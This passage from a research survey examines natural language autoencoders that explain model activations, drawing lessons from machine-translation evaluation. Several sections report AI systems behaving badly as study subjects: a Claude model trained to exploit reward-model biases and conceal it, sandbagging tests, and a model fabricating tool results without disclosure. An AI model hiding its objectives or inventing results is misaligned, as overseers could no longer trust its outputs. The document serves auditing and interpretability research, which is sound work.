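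Li and colleagues also did the reverse, teaching the made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. LIT still gave answers matching those facts 27% of the time on average across six attributes, although the target contained no such information for it to report. When both models had learned the facts, the average was 24%.

This last comparison is weaker than it looks. Each attribute in this version had at most ten possible values, so guessing from the list could score at least 10%, and more if some values were common. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 25%, so the activations may have contained little about these facts. The shuffled test is more convincing, because its wrong answers tended towards the verbalizer's own priors. But neither method is an NLA or was trained on reconstruction, so the effect may be a different size in NLAs.

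Some results with NLAs are more encouraging. Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, which should remove much of what the two models have in common, and gave the difference to a verbalizer. For most of the models, the explanations revealed the secret word. Reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results, even for models not used in that training.

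Both sets of results can be right. "Moon" and "ship" are ordinary words that any verbalizer has learned, and the only new fact is that this particular model is hiding one of them. Li and colleagues' made-up attributes were entirely new to the verbalizer. A verbalizer may therefore be able to report which familiar idea is active in the target, but not a fact it has never learned.

Anthropic's researchers audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. That model's training data included fake documents about an Oxford study of these biases. They built the NLA from the altered model itself, then trained it only on ordinary text. Some of the NLA's explanations named the Oxford study, even for generic prompts.

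The verbalizer had information about that study in its weights before it received any activations, so it might have supplied the name itself. The effect of layer choice is evidence that the activations mattered too. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias, while NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model did not, though they often mentioned the particular biases. If the explanations had come only from the verbalizer's weights, the layer should have made little difference. The source hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the altered model has learned, because the verbalizer's knowledge came from that model, but it matters a great deal for determining whether the model was representing the study while it wrote a particular answer.

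Šekrst and Geld see a parallel in human psychology, where people's accounts of their own behavior can differ from the process that governs it. Such an account can still convince a listener who makes the same assumptions about why people act. An NLA's reconstructor is in much the same position as that listener.

### What a less dependent decoder would change

The obvious remedy is to use a decoder that has less in common with the encoder, which would expose conventions that only one encoder-decoder pair uses. In Dingeto's artificial settings, the separately trained reconstructor that exposed the private codes also gave rescaled scores 0.17 to 0.38 lower than the original reconstructor did. Dingeto then trained another reconstructor on descriptions with different sentence patterns and a different order of facts, and got almost the same result, so the codes were specific to the original pair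 and not to the template.

Building the reconstructor from another company's model would not remove information that nearly every model has learned. Such a reconstructor would still associate a Joseon chronicle with kings and formal prose. Similarly, X-Check sends a translation back through several systems, but any of them might have learned who leads North Korea.

A decoder with very little knowledge would repair fewer errors, but it would also understand less. A word-for-word dictionary would turn the German "Kim" back into "Kim" and expose the missing words, but it would mangle good translations too. Similarly, BERTScore tracked human ratings less well when Moon and colleagues used their least-trained return system. An independent encoder can also perform worse. When Li and colleagues had a Ministral model read a Llama model's activations with LIT, accuracy on the currency questions fell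 from 79% to zero.

Using an independently trained reconstructor also doesn't remove the averaging, because any reconstructor that minimizes squared error will discount an unreliable name. Lek and colleagues therefore changed the task. Their Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and trains it to remove the noise. In their example of four directions, a noisy copy might lie halfway between "right" and "up". The word "horizontal" would then identify the direction as "right", even though it didn't improve the ordinary score. Flow-NLA rewards the verbalizer for explanations that help at many noise levels.

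| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% |

The explanations remained about as useful for answering questions about the text. This is an improvement, but most of the claims still had no support. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward also favors predicting the activation over agreeing with the source, so it can still encourage unsupported wording.

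Some false details would go undetected with any decoder, because activations often lack the specific facts that explanations state. If an activation doesn't contain a king's name, reconstructing it can't reveal that the explanation named the wrong king. Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer directly for claims that affected the reconstruction. The reward rose because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, but a separate check of individual claims found no improvement.

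## What machine translation used in place of round-trip scores

Most translation researchers stopped translating back and began to evaluate the forward translation itself, instead of solving the problem of shared assumptions with a better return system. They compared the forward translation with a human translation of the same text, asked people to rate it, or trained programs to predict those ratings.

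### Comparing the translation with a human one

The simplest approach scores a translation by how much it overlaps with a reference. BLEU, which Somers and others applied to round trips, was built for this purpose. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, p is the share of the translation's runs that also occur in the reference:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

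The brevity penalty is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and falls towards 0 as the translation gets shorter. Without it, a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to match the reference.

Suppose the reference is "The committee will meet on Tuesday in the town hall." One system writes "The committee will meet on Thursday in the town hall." Another writes "On Tuesday the committee meets at the town hall."

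| Length of run | Matches, "Thursday" version | Matches, "Tuesday" version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 of 10 | 7 of 9 |
| 2 words | 7 of 9 | 4 of 8 |
| 3 words | 5 of 8 | 1 of 7 |
| 4 words | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 |
| BLEU | 0.66 | 0 |

The translation with the wrong day scores 0.66, and the correct one scores 0 because it shares no four-word run with the reference. Researchers usually add up the counts over a whole test set, where a total of zero is rare, and use a smoothed version for single sentences. But BLEU still rewards matching words whether or not the meaning is correct.

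Even so, comparing a translation with a reference reveals errors that a round trip can hide. A system that leaves "reclassified" in English gets no credit for it, because the German reference doesn't contain the word. If the reference contains Kim Jong Un's full name, a translation with only "Kim" loses points, and there is no return system to restore the missing words.

However, the reference translation may itself be poor. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) had people rate its professional references alongside the output of translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the English-to-Chinese reference ranked 11th to 13th of 19. BLEU's agreement with human ratings was 0.15 lower in language pairs with weak references than in those with strong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

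### Asking people to rate translations and mark errors

In direct assessment, people score each translation from 0 to 100. Some raters are harsher than others, so the organizers of WMT19 standardized each person's scores, as Moon and colleagues describe. For example, an 80 from a rater whose scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 20 becomes +1, as does a 90 from a rater whose scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 10.

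In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each error in a translation and record its type and severity, which shows what is wrong in a way that a single number doesn't. A minor error generally subtracts 1 point and a major one 5. Lavie and colleagues illustrate their task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" An annotator might mark "Spanish" as a major error, "I" as another and the exclamation mark as a minor one. The score would then be −5 − 5 − 1 = −11.

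Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines the two methods. Annotators mark errors and their severity but not their type, then rate the whole translation on a scale where 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs in 2025 and MQM for the other two.

Human judgments are only a rough standard. For the ESA pairs, Lavie and colleagues compared two sets of human error annotations using an F1 score, which is 100% when the marked characters and severities match exactly. The average was 47%, ranging from 93% for English to Maasai, where annotators often marked an entire passage as wrong, to 12% for English to Japanese. Mistakes in good translations are few and small, and people often disagree about where they are.

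### Programs that predict human ratings

Human rating is slow and expensive, so researchers train programs to imitate it, the best known being the COMET family. COMET-22 uses a language model to turn the source text, the translation and a reference into vectors, then predicts a quality score from them. Its developers trained it on WMT direct assessments from 2017 to 2019 and another set of rated translations. Unlike BLEU, it can learn that "meets" is a good substitute for "will meet" but "Thursday" is not one for "Tuesday".

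Newer programs use larger models and more ratings. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's open Gemma 3 models to evaluate translations. They trained MetricX-25 first on direct assessments and then on a mixture of those and MQM scores, and its input indicates which kind of score to predict. They trained GemSpanEval on past MQM annotations to mark the errors in a translation.

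Quality estimation scores a translation without a reference translation. The term once meant predicting how much editing a translation would need, but now usually means predicting its human rating. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET-22, predicts this rating from only the source and the translation. A general-purpose language model can also do this when prompted for a score. GEMBA-v2 prompts GPT-4.1 mini this way, and TASER uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

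For someone with an English letter and its Finnish translation, quality estimation is the closest substitute for a round trip, because it needs only those two texts. It skips the translation back into English, which can introduce new errors or hide existing ones. But a user who can't check the Finnish also can't check whether the program evaluates it accurately, and has to trust that it does.

### A yearly test of the metrics

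Each year, WMT tests the metrics themselves. Teams receive source texts and translations, usually with references, and score the translations. People rate the same translations, and the organizers rank the metrics by how well their scores agree with the human ratings. In 2025 the test covered 48 metrics and about 20 translation systems for each language pair.

The organizers measure a metric's agreement with human ratings in two ways. At the system level, they take each pair of translation systems and calculate from the human ratings how confident they can be that one is better than the other. They do the same with the metric's scores, and the metric gets a higher mark the closer the two confidence levels are. At the segment level, they check whether the metric's scores and the human rater's scores put two translations of the same passage, often several sentences long, in the same order or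 are both tied.

The task also includes metrics called Sentinels, which lack information needed to judge a translation. One reads only the translation and another only the source. If a Sentinel does well, the test is probably too easy or contains misleading clues.

The table shows some of the 2025 results, averaged over the 14 language pairs with references.

| Metric | Uses a reference? | System level | Segment level |
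|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge | No | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| TASER with reference | Yes | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Claude 4, prompted as a judge | No | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GEMBA-v2 | No | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| YiSi-1, which compares word meanings | Yes | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| chrF, which counts runs of characters | Yes | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| MetricX-25 with reference | Yes | 0.73 | 0.54 |
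| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Sentinel that reads only the translation | No | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Sentinel that reads only the source | No | 0.51 | 0.19 |

Language models acting as judges were best at ranking translation systems, with GPT-4.1 and TASER about equally good. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which measure similarity to a reference translation, did best at the segment level. This surprised the organizers, because trained metrics such as COMET had done better in earlier years. They suggest the result may have changed because the passages were harder, longer and fewer, and covered a wider range of languages. Calculating system-level agreement differently gave nearly the same ranking of metrics.

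The Sentinel that uses only the source gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it can't distinguish between systems, and 0.51 is roughly what a useless metric scores at the system level. CometKiwi scored barely higher than that, and slightly lower than the Sentinel that doesn't use the source. Fluent translations are often good, so a metric can appear to measure accuracy while mostly measuring fluency.

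The same Sentinel also helps explain Claude 4's low segment-level score of 0.35. It scores every pair as a tie, so its score of 0.19 means that human raters tied about 19% of the pairs. Ordering every pair at random would get half of the remaining 81% right, for a score of about 0.40. Claude probably scored lower than this because it gave the same score to many translations that people rated differently. Its strong system-level result shows that its scores do contain information about quality.

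Finding the errors is harder. GemSpanEval had the highest average F1 of the programs that mark errors, at 13%, compared with 47% for a second human annotator.

By 2026 the main concern had shifted towards cost. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland (2026) notes that judges based on language models can be complex and costly to develop and deploy, and describes an entry designed to work with faster, cheaper models. The organizers' main conclusion that year was that "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference program on Machine Translate's *WMT26*. WMT (2026) also added a task in which programs decide whether a passage is free of errors, which is close to what the letter-writer wants to know.

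### Systems tuned to the metric

Developers often use a metric to improve their translation systems. They may reward a system for high scores during training, or have it produce many translations and keep the one the metric rates best. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) presents the organizers' early, automatic comparison of the 2025 systems and warns that it may favor systems that use a metric to choose among translations. The official ranking used human ratings.

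Lavie and colleagues measured the effect by repeating their analysis without the translation systems that might have been tuned to a metric. COMET-22's system-level agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.77, while BLEU's and GPT-4.1's hardly changed. They caution developers against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training. Citing FVE as evidence for an NLA's explanations goes against this advice, because the NLA was trained to reduce the reconstruction error that FVE measures.

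### Wrong languages and neglected languages

Some systems in 2025 wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script. Several, for example, used Latin letters for Serbian when the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified the worst translations, those rated below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached an F1 score of 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, COMET-22 42% and BLEU 18%. The comparison favored the metrics because the researchers chose the cut-off that gave each one its best result.

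Metrics are also weak in languages with little written material. One set of tests compared metric scores with human ratings of how much meaning each translation kept, across 11 language pairs involving sub-Saharan African languages. Most correlations were below 0.4, and for Portuguese to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, they fell to about 0.1. MetricX-25, the strongest trained entry, did no better than chrF, which only counts matching characters.

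Language models may not know such languages well enough to be good judges. In a separate part of their benchmark, Burkert and colleagues asked more than 50 models whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. Linguists had chosen sentences that models found hard. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored only 0.36, and the models usually erred by accepting bad grammar. Burkert and colleagues also cite evidence that language models favor their own output when acting as judges.

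### Planting errors to test the metrics

A metric's scores can closely match human judgments on ordinary translations and still miss a particular kind of error. To find such gaps, WMT invites researchers to build challenge sets, which are collections of translations designed to make metrics give the wrong scores. The builders send their examples to the organizers, the competing teams score them without knowing what each one tests, and the builders then analyze the scores. Because the builders created the errors, they know which ones a good metric should detect.

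CoDrift, one of the 2025 sets, contains translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. The set varies how long the irrelevant part is and how close it stays to the original topic. CometKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores. These translations fail in a similar way to an NLA explanation that gets the general subject right but invents the details.

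Another set, GAMBIT+, tests for gender bias. Its source texts, in English, Turkish or Finnish, mention a person's occupation without indicating gender. Each has two translations into a language such as Arabic or Russian, where the grammar requires choosing a gender. The translations differ only in gender, so a fair metric should score them about equally. Every metric in the analysis showed a statistically significant difference. The average gap, after normalization, was under 4% for some metrics but over 100% for UvA-MT. Most metrics favored masculine versions overall, though often not for nurses, midwives or cleaners.

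UvA-MT scores a translation by the probability a language model assigns to it, which may explain the size of its gap. If the model assigns a higher probability to masculine translations of "engineer", a feminine translation will get a lower score even though the source doesn't give the engineer's gender. This is the same shared-prior problem, even though the method uses no return translation.

A third challenge set, MSLC25, includes empty texts, text in the wrong language and mixtures of languages. Some metrics gave unexpected scores even to empty texts. Challenge sets can reveal a metric's failure to detect an error, which an average correlation could hide. They don't measure how common the error is in practice, because their builders choose the examples.

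### Round trips as one signal among several

None of the main 2025 entries that Lavie and colleagues describe relies on a round trip. But a round trip can still add information to a better method, and Zhuo and colleagues measured how much. Using human ratings collected at WMT from 2015 to 2021, they predicted each translation's rating from round-trip scores alone (including BLEU and BERTScore), from COMET-QE alone (an earlier version of COMET that needs no reference), and from both together.

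| Predictor | Correlation with human ratings, Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip scores | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| COMET-QE | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.67 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in human ratings that a straight-line prediction accounts for. For English to German, round-trip scores alone account for about 20% and COMET-QE for 41%. Together they account for 45%, compared with about 61% if they had captured separate information, so COMET-QE already contains most of the information that round-trip scores provide about human ratings. For Chinese to English, adding round-trip scores to COMET-QE raises the share from 22% to 23%.

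Nearly all of the English-to-German signal came from BERTScore. On its own, round-trip BERTScore had a correlation of 0.44 with the human ratings, compared with 0.20 for round-trip BLEU. This fits Moon and colleagues' finding that round trips work better when the measure compares meanings. For Chinese to English, both measures had a correlation of only 0.22.

The improvement from adding round trips is small, but it requires no new references or human ratings of the texts being tested. Zhuo and colleagues also cite Agrawal and others, who found in 2022 that round trips could complement a strong quality-estimation system even without comparing sentence meanings. Where no good quality-estimation system exists, a round trip may still be the best test available, which is why Burkert and colleagues use one.

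### People who can read both sides

All the methods that replaced round trips depend on people who know both languages. These people write the references, provide the ratings COMET is trained on, and make the judgments used to check whether a language model rates translations well. Evaluation stops when they are unavailable. In July 2026, WMT dropped English to Korean from its metrics task because it couldn't get human ratings, and English to Japanese because it might not get them.

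WMT also stopped having translators write references from scratch that year. The 2026 references came from editing machine translations or from automatic generation and selection. This saves human effort, but an edited reference may keep some of the original system's wording and even its mistakes, so metrics that count matching words could favor that system.

Nobody can read an activation the way a bilingual person reads a source text, so nobody can write a reference explanation or mark an explanation's errors against the vector. Claude's warm-start summaries can't serve as references because they are guesses from the text alone, and there are no expert ratings to train a metric like COMET for explanations. Of the methods used in translation, challenge sets are the easiest to adapt, because researchers can plant a fact in a model and check whether the explanations mention it.

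## Testing activation explanations against known answers

Researchers can check whether an explanation mentions a fact that a good explanation ought to include. They can plant the fact, infer it from the text, or establish it by running the model again to see what it does. Another model usually judges whether the explanation mentions the fact. The reconstructor isn't involved, so a private code or a silent repair can't raise the score.

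A human translation of a letter can be used to check every sentence of another translation, but a planted secret word checks only one claim in an explanation that may make ten. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the verbalizer may have left the fact out or the activation may never have contained it.

### Five tests from the original paper

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which a grader model reads explanations and answers a question whose answer the researchers know.

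- Classification asks about properties of the text, such as its topic.
- Suffix selection asks which of several continuations really follows the text.
- The user-traits test asks about things that the text implies about a user, such as gender or occupation.
- CoT Hints uses a transcript of about 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside one option in each. The square marks either the right answer every time or a wrong answer every time, and the explanation should reveal which.
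- Safety Sandbagging asks whether an assistant gave a certain answer out of ethical concern. (Sandbagging means doing worse than one can on purpose.)

The researchers ran the tests on NLAs for three Claude models at several stages of training. For all three, the scores improved as FVE rose, but some of the gains were small. On Classification, the NLA for Opus 4.6 scored 83% before reconstruction training began and 86% at the end.

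Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests can therefore compare one NLA with another, or with an earlier version of itself, but they don't show that an NLA reveals anything an auditor couldn't learn by reading the text. They also mostly measure accuracy, not faithfulness. Whether the black square marks right answers is a fact about the transcript, and a verbalizer could report it correctly even if the target model didn't use the square.

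An explanation can also do well on questions like these by getting only the topic right. Lek and colleagues control for this with hard negatives, which are explanations of closely related texts for which the right answer is different. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ only in who lent the book to whom, so an explanation that mentions only the loan of a book doesn't help the judge decide who lent it. They divide the probability the judge gives the right answer after reading the matching explanation by the probability it gives that answer after reading the hard negative. Just after the warm start, this ratio was typically between 1.8 and 3, depending on the model. Within a few hundred training steps, it rose to between 3.3 and 11.

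This is good evidence that reconstruction training adds specific information, even though unsupported claims became more common in the same training runs.

### Comparing FVE across models

Within a training run, explanations usually become more informative as FVE rises, at least for a while. The link is much weaker between models. Of the three Claude NLAs, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training but the best score on four of the five tests.

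Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the target models differ and each NLA had its own training budget. A stronger model's activations may contain more of the information being tested. FVE also measures error relative to the variance of each model's activations. An average squared error of 0.12 gives an FVE of 0.70 if the variance is 0.40, but 0.60 if the variance is 0.30, even though the reconstructions are equally close.

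The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models show a similar mismatch. The table lists the models from lowest FVE to highest, based on Blasi Núñez and colleagues' finding that FVE on their prompts rose with model size. The scores are from Lek and colleagues. The last column shows how well a judge could predict from the explanation whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

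| Target model | Classification | Suffix selection | Predicting the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 84% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 65% |

Llama's NLA had the highest FVE but ranked third on classification and far behind on predicting behavior, though Llama's behavior may just be harder to predict. A higher FVE also didn't mean that an NLA recovered more secret words from fine-tuned models. At the best token position for each model, Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered more words with Qwen's NLA than with the smaller Gemma's, and more with the larger Gemma's than with Llama's.

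Four models are too few to rule out a relationship. But FVEs would be little help in choosing between two NLAs for different models.

### Which claims are true

Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims for the deletion test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and also sorted them by specificity. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the share of each type that was true, and The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* gives the same figures for themes and details.

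| Type of claim | Example | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a certain quotation | 24% |

Even claims about the general theme are wrong about a third of the time. The percentages are approximate because Haiku sometimes miscategorized claims, but the gap between claims about themes and all other claims is too large for occasional errors to explain.

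This NLA had a lower FVE than Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims were true. The comparison is rough because the two judges followed different rules.

Anthropic's researchers give a claim more weight when it recurs. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that also appeared at earlier positions were more likely to be true. Recurrence is useful evidence if the verbalizer fills in missing details at random, because it would rarely produce the same false detail twice. But neighboring activations share most of their context, so a verbalizer that always fills a gap the same way, such as by naming the most famous king of a dynasty, would repeat the same mistake at all ten positions.

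### A game with a planted motive

The auditing game is closer to how NLAs are meant to be used. An auditor has to find out why a model behaves oddly, and the researchers already know the answer because they deliberately caused the behavior.

The target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. The fake Oxford study in its training data listed 52 biases, and further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide this. Some were harmless, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but others were harmful, such as avoiding advice to see a doctor. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose because it didn't know about the paper that had introduced the game. The agent could talk to the target and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, use a sparse autoencoder or search the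 training data. To win, it had to do more than list odd behaviors in its report; it had to establish that the target knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the target model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found explanations that connected the chocolate to "known reward model biases".

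The result is encouraging because the explanations led an investigator to a correct answer that was hard to reach by other means. Summarizing the conversation would not have been enough, since an omelette recipe doesn't mention reward models. But about six in seven runs with an NLA still failed. In a real audit, nobody would know the answer in advance, so someone would have to recognize the correct report among several wrong ones.

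NLAs also helped only in limited ways. They didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that auditors found. They made no difference when the agent could search the first part of the training data, because that part contained the fake documents and a search for "reward model" found them almost immediately.

The grading may also have helped slightly. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric adapted from an earlier version of the game. Because the old rubric undervalued evidence from inside the model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause giving credit for it, and two of them checked the new rubric by grading 22 reports by hand. Auditors with a sparse autoencoder could have benefited from the same clause, but they did no better than before.

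Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment. The planted motive came with documents that named and described it in plain English, so the target had probably learned a clear concept that a verbalizer could put into words. A motive that emerged by accident during training might not have a name.

A planted-fact test can also mislead if the explanations would mention the planted word anyway. Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked for this by measuring how often the explanations for each secret-keeping model mentioned the other models' words. For most words, this was rare. But the NLAs often wrote "book", and to a lesser extent "song", whichever model's activations they were given, so their apparent success with those two words meant little. Planted-fact tests need this kind of control to measure the false-positive rate.

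The NLA did less well when the planted change was a broad habit rather than a single word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues took three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports, and had an agent work out from each tool's output what had changed. On a scale from 1 to 5, the agent averaged 2.7 with the NLA, 3.2 with an activation oracle and 3.6 with a simpler method that needs no training. An agent that could only send the models a few prompts scored 1.8. The NLA's explanations sometimes mentioned financial advice, but nearly all opened with a genre label, such as "Blog-style article tone". The agent mistook these labels for the main finding, which explains part of the low score.

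### Tests designed around an auditor's questions

Bazzani and Mossing built a wider set of tests based on questions that auditors ask. They ran the tests on Qwen3-8B and used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge most of the results.

| Test | What the researchers know | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Latent knowledge | A writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book | The judge infers the right group from the explanations |
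| Hint influence | Whether a misleading hint changed the model's answer | The judge tells the affected answers from the others |
| Fabrication | The model made up a record after a tool failed | The explanation indicates that the record is false |
| Secret word | The word that a model hints at but never says | The judge names it within three guesses |
| MATH | The problem and the model's answer | One of five explanations describes a plausible method |

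The latent-knowledge tests address the objection that anyone could answer by reading the text. They use about 900 blog posts, 1,000 excerpts from books written between 1700 and 1920, and 850 English essays by writers with nine native languages. Bazzani and Mossing removed documents that gave the answer away, then asked Qwen3-8B itself to name each attribute, using 32 wordings of the question. With almost every wording, the model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of activations at a few points in the document than when it read the document.

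Qwen's activations therefore seem to contain information that Qwen can't use when asked for it. The warm start may partly explain this result, because it used summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. If those summaries often mentioned Victorian prose, the verbalizer would have learned to turn certain patterns in the activations into dates, a skill that Qwen lacked, but the activations must still have contained those patterns. The objection still applies to stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, which leaves an NLA little to add, so these particular tests won't work for auditing a model of that level.

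The hint-influence test resembles CoT Hints but tests for a fact about the model rather than the text. Qwen sees 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. If it picks the marked option, it may have followed the mark, or it may have chosen that answer anyway. Bazzani and Mossing ask the question again without the mark to find out which. If Qwen now answers correctly, the hint influenced it, and if it gives the same wrong answer, the hint didn't. They kept only questions on which at least four of five attempts agreed, leaving 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. The judge reads the explanation at the final black square, along with 48 labeled examples from other cases, and estimates the probability that the hint influenced the answer.

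This test comes the closest of these to checking faithfulness, because the right answer depends on what caused the model's behavior and can't be inferred from the question alone.

In the fabrication test, Qwen has to look something up with a broken tool, invents the result and doesn't disclose this. The judge looks for phrases such as "mock license records" in explanations of the invented passage. On honest transcripts, it raised a false alarm only about 1% of the time. The results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use the test to compare NLAs, but they did use it to study averaging the activations over a stretch of text and explaining the average, which saves money. Wider stretches made fabrication easier to detect, until they extended past the invented passage, but made secret words harder to recover, because the word appeared mostly in explanations of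 the start of the model's reply. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for therefore won't know which width to use.

MATH has the weakest answer key, because nobody knows how Qwen reached its answer.

### Scores that fall while reconstruction improves

Bazzani and Mossing followed the scores through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, averaged over 12 training runs (four designs of NLA, with three runs each). In the first 100 rounds, every score rose sharply. After that they went separate ways:

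- Recovery of secret words kept improving for most of the training.
- Hint influence and the age of blog authors stayed roughly level.
- MATH and the period of a book got worse, although the reconstruction reward was still rising.

The NLA with the best reconstruction score was therefore not the best one for an auditor interested in mathematical reasoning or historical period, though more training would have helped an auditor interested in secret words.

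Bazzani and Mossing offer three explanations, which fit different tests.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may lack information about hint influence and blog age, where longer training and changes to the NLA's design didn't help. Even Opus 4.8 was much worse at guessing a blogger's age from the text than at guessing the other two attributes, so Qwen may have picked up little about age. Hint influence depends on whether the model would have answered differently without the mark, and the activation need not contain that information. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment by Karvonen and others in which several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior.

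An explanation may leave out information that the activation contains because other details are more useful for reconstruction. The paper gives this reason for the declines on MATH and historical period. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens in these runs, so a phrase that helps the reconstructor a little will lose its place to one that helps more. Missing information can't explain the declines because the target model is frozen, so its activations contained the same information about a book's period at round 500 as at round 100.

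Secret words were still becoming easier to recover late in training, which suggests that more or better training of the verbalizer on the same objective would help recover them.

A probe could help tell these cases apart. If a simple classifier could read a blogger's age from the activations much better than a judge could from the explanations, the activations would contain the information and the verbalizer would be leaving it out. If the classifier failed too, it would be more likely that the activations lacked the information, though a simple classifier can miss information stored in a complicated form.

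The results depended on the NLA's design as well as the length of training. One version gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, and another added a learned summary of earlier positions in the text. Both still reconstructed only the original activation. The summary of earlier positions improved results on historical period, which fits the idea that many small signs spread over a passage indicate a book's period.

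### Rewarding true claims

If reconstruction doesn't reward truth, the obvious remedy is to reward truth directly. Bazzani and Mossing gave Opus 4.8 the source text, four continuations of it and a group of explanations, and asked for a score from 1 to 9 for the accuracy of each. With s as that score, they added

β × (s − 5)/4, where β = 0.0213

to the reconstruction reward. An explanation with a perfect score gains 0.0213 and one with the lowest score loses as much. They chose β so that this term would account for about half of the differences between rewards.

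Applying this reward throughout training made false claims rarer, but mainly because the explanations became less specific. For the text about Cornell gift cards and the Korean language program, the ordinary NLA's explanation included a made-up event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the accuracy-trained NLA's explanation described an academic event in a "likely university setting". For a page of indie music listings, the ordinary NLA's explanation described a blog in Washington, DC, while the accuracy-trained NLA's described a "Music listing involving release or artist context".

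A simple calculation shows why this happens. Suppose a true detail earns 1 point, a false one loses 1 point, and a vague remark earns nothing. A detail that is right with probability p then earns 2p − 1 points on average. If details are right 24% of the time, as with the Opus 4.6 NLA, each one loses 0.52 points on average, so the verbalizer scores higher by leaving it out. The judge's instructions gave vague statements almost no credit, but that is still more than such a detail earns on average. The verbalizer can't learn to get the details right if the activation doesn't contain them. Leaving them out also does little harm to reconstruction, because the reconstructor has already learned to give unreliable details little weight.

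Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained the NLA in the usual way for 500 rounds and added the accuracy reward only for the last 50. Claims that could be checked against the text became substantially more accurate, while Opus's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. Of the other tests, only the one for concepts injected into the target showed a clear loss. Fifty rounds may be enough to discourage the least reliable claims but too few to change the verbalizer's style.

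Opus 4.8 both gave the rewards and graded the claims afterwards, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from the NLA learning what Opus accepts. The result would be more convincing if a different judge or a human check confirmed it.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, reports a cruder version of the same idea. The extra reward is the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also occur in the source text. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE rose only from 0.413 to 0.419. Two NLAs with nearly the same FVE can therefore differ more than threefold in the share of their names and numbers that occur in the source text.

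The post doesn't establish whether the verbalizer got better at reading names or more cautious about writing them. Leaving out doubtful names would also raise the share that are correct. Ten judge models preferred the new explanations 84% of the time, which suggests that those explanations didn't merely contain less information.

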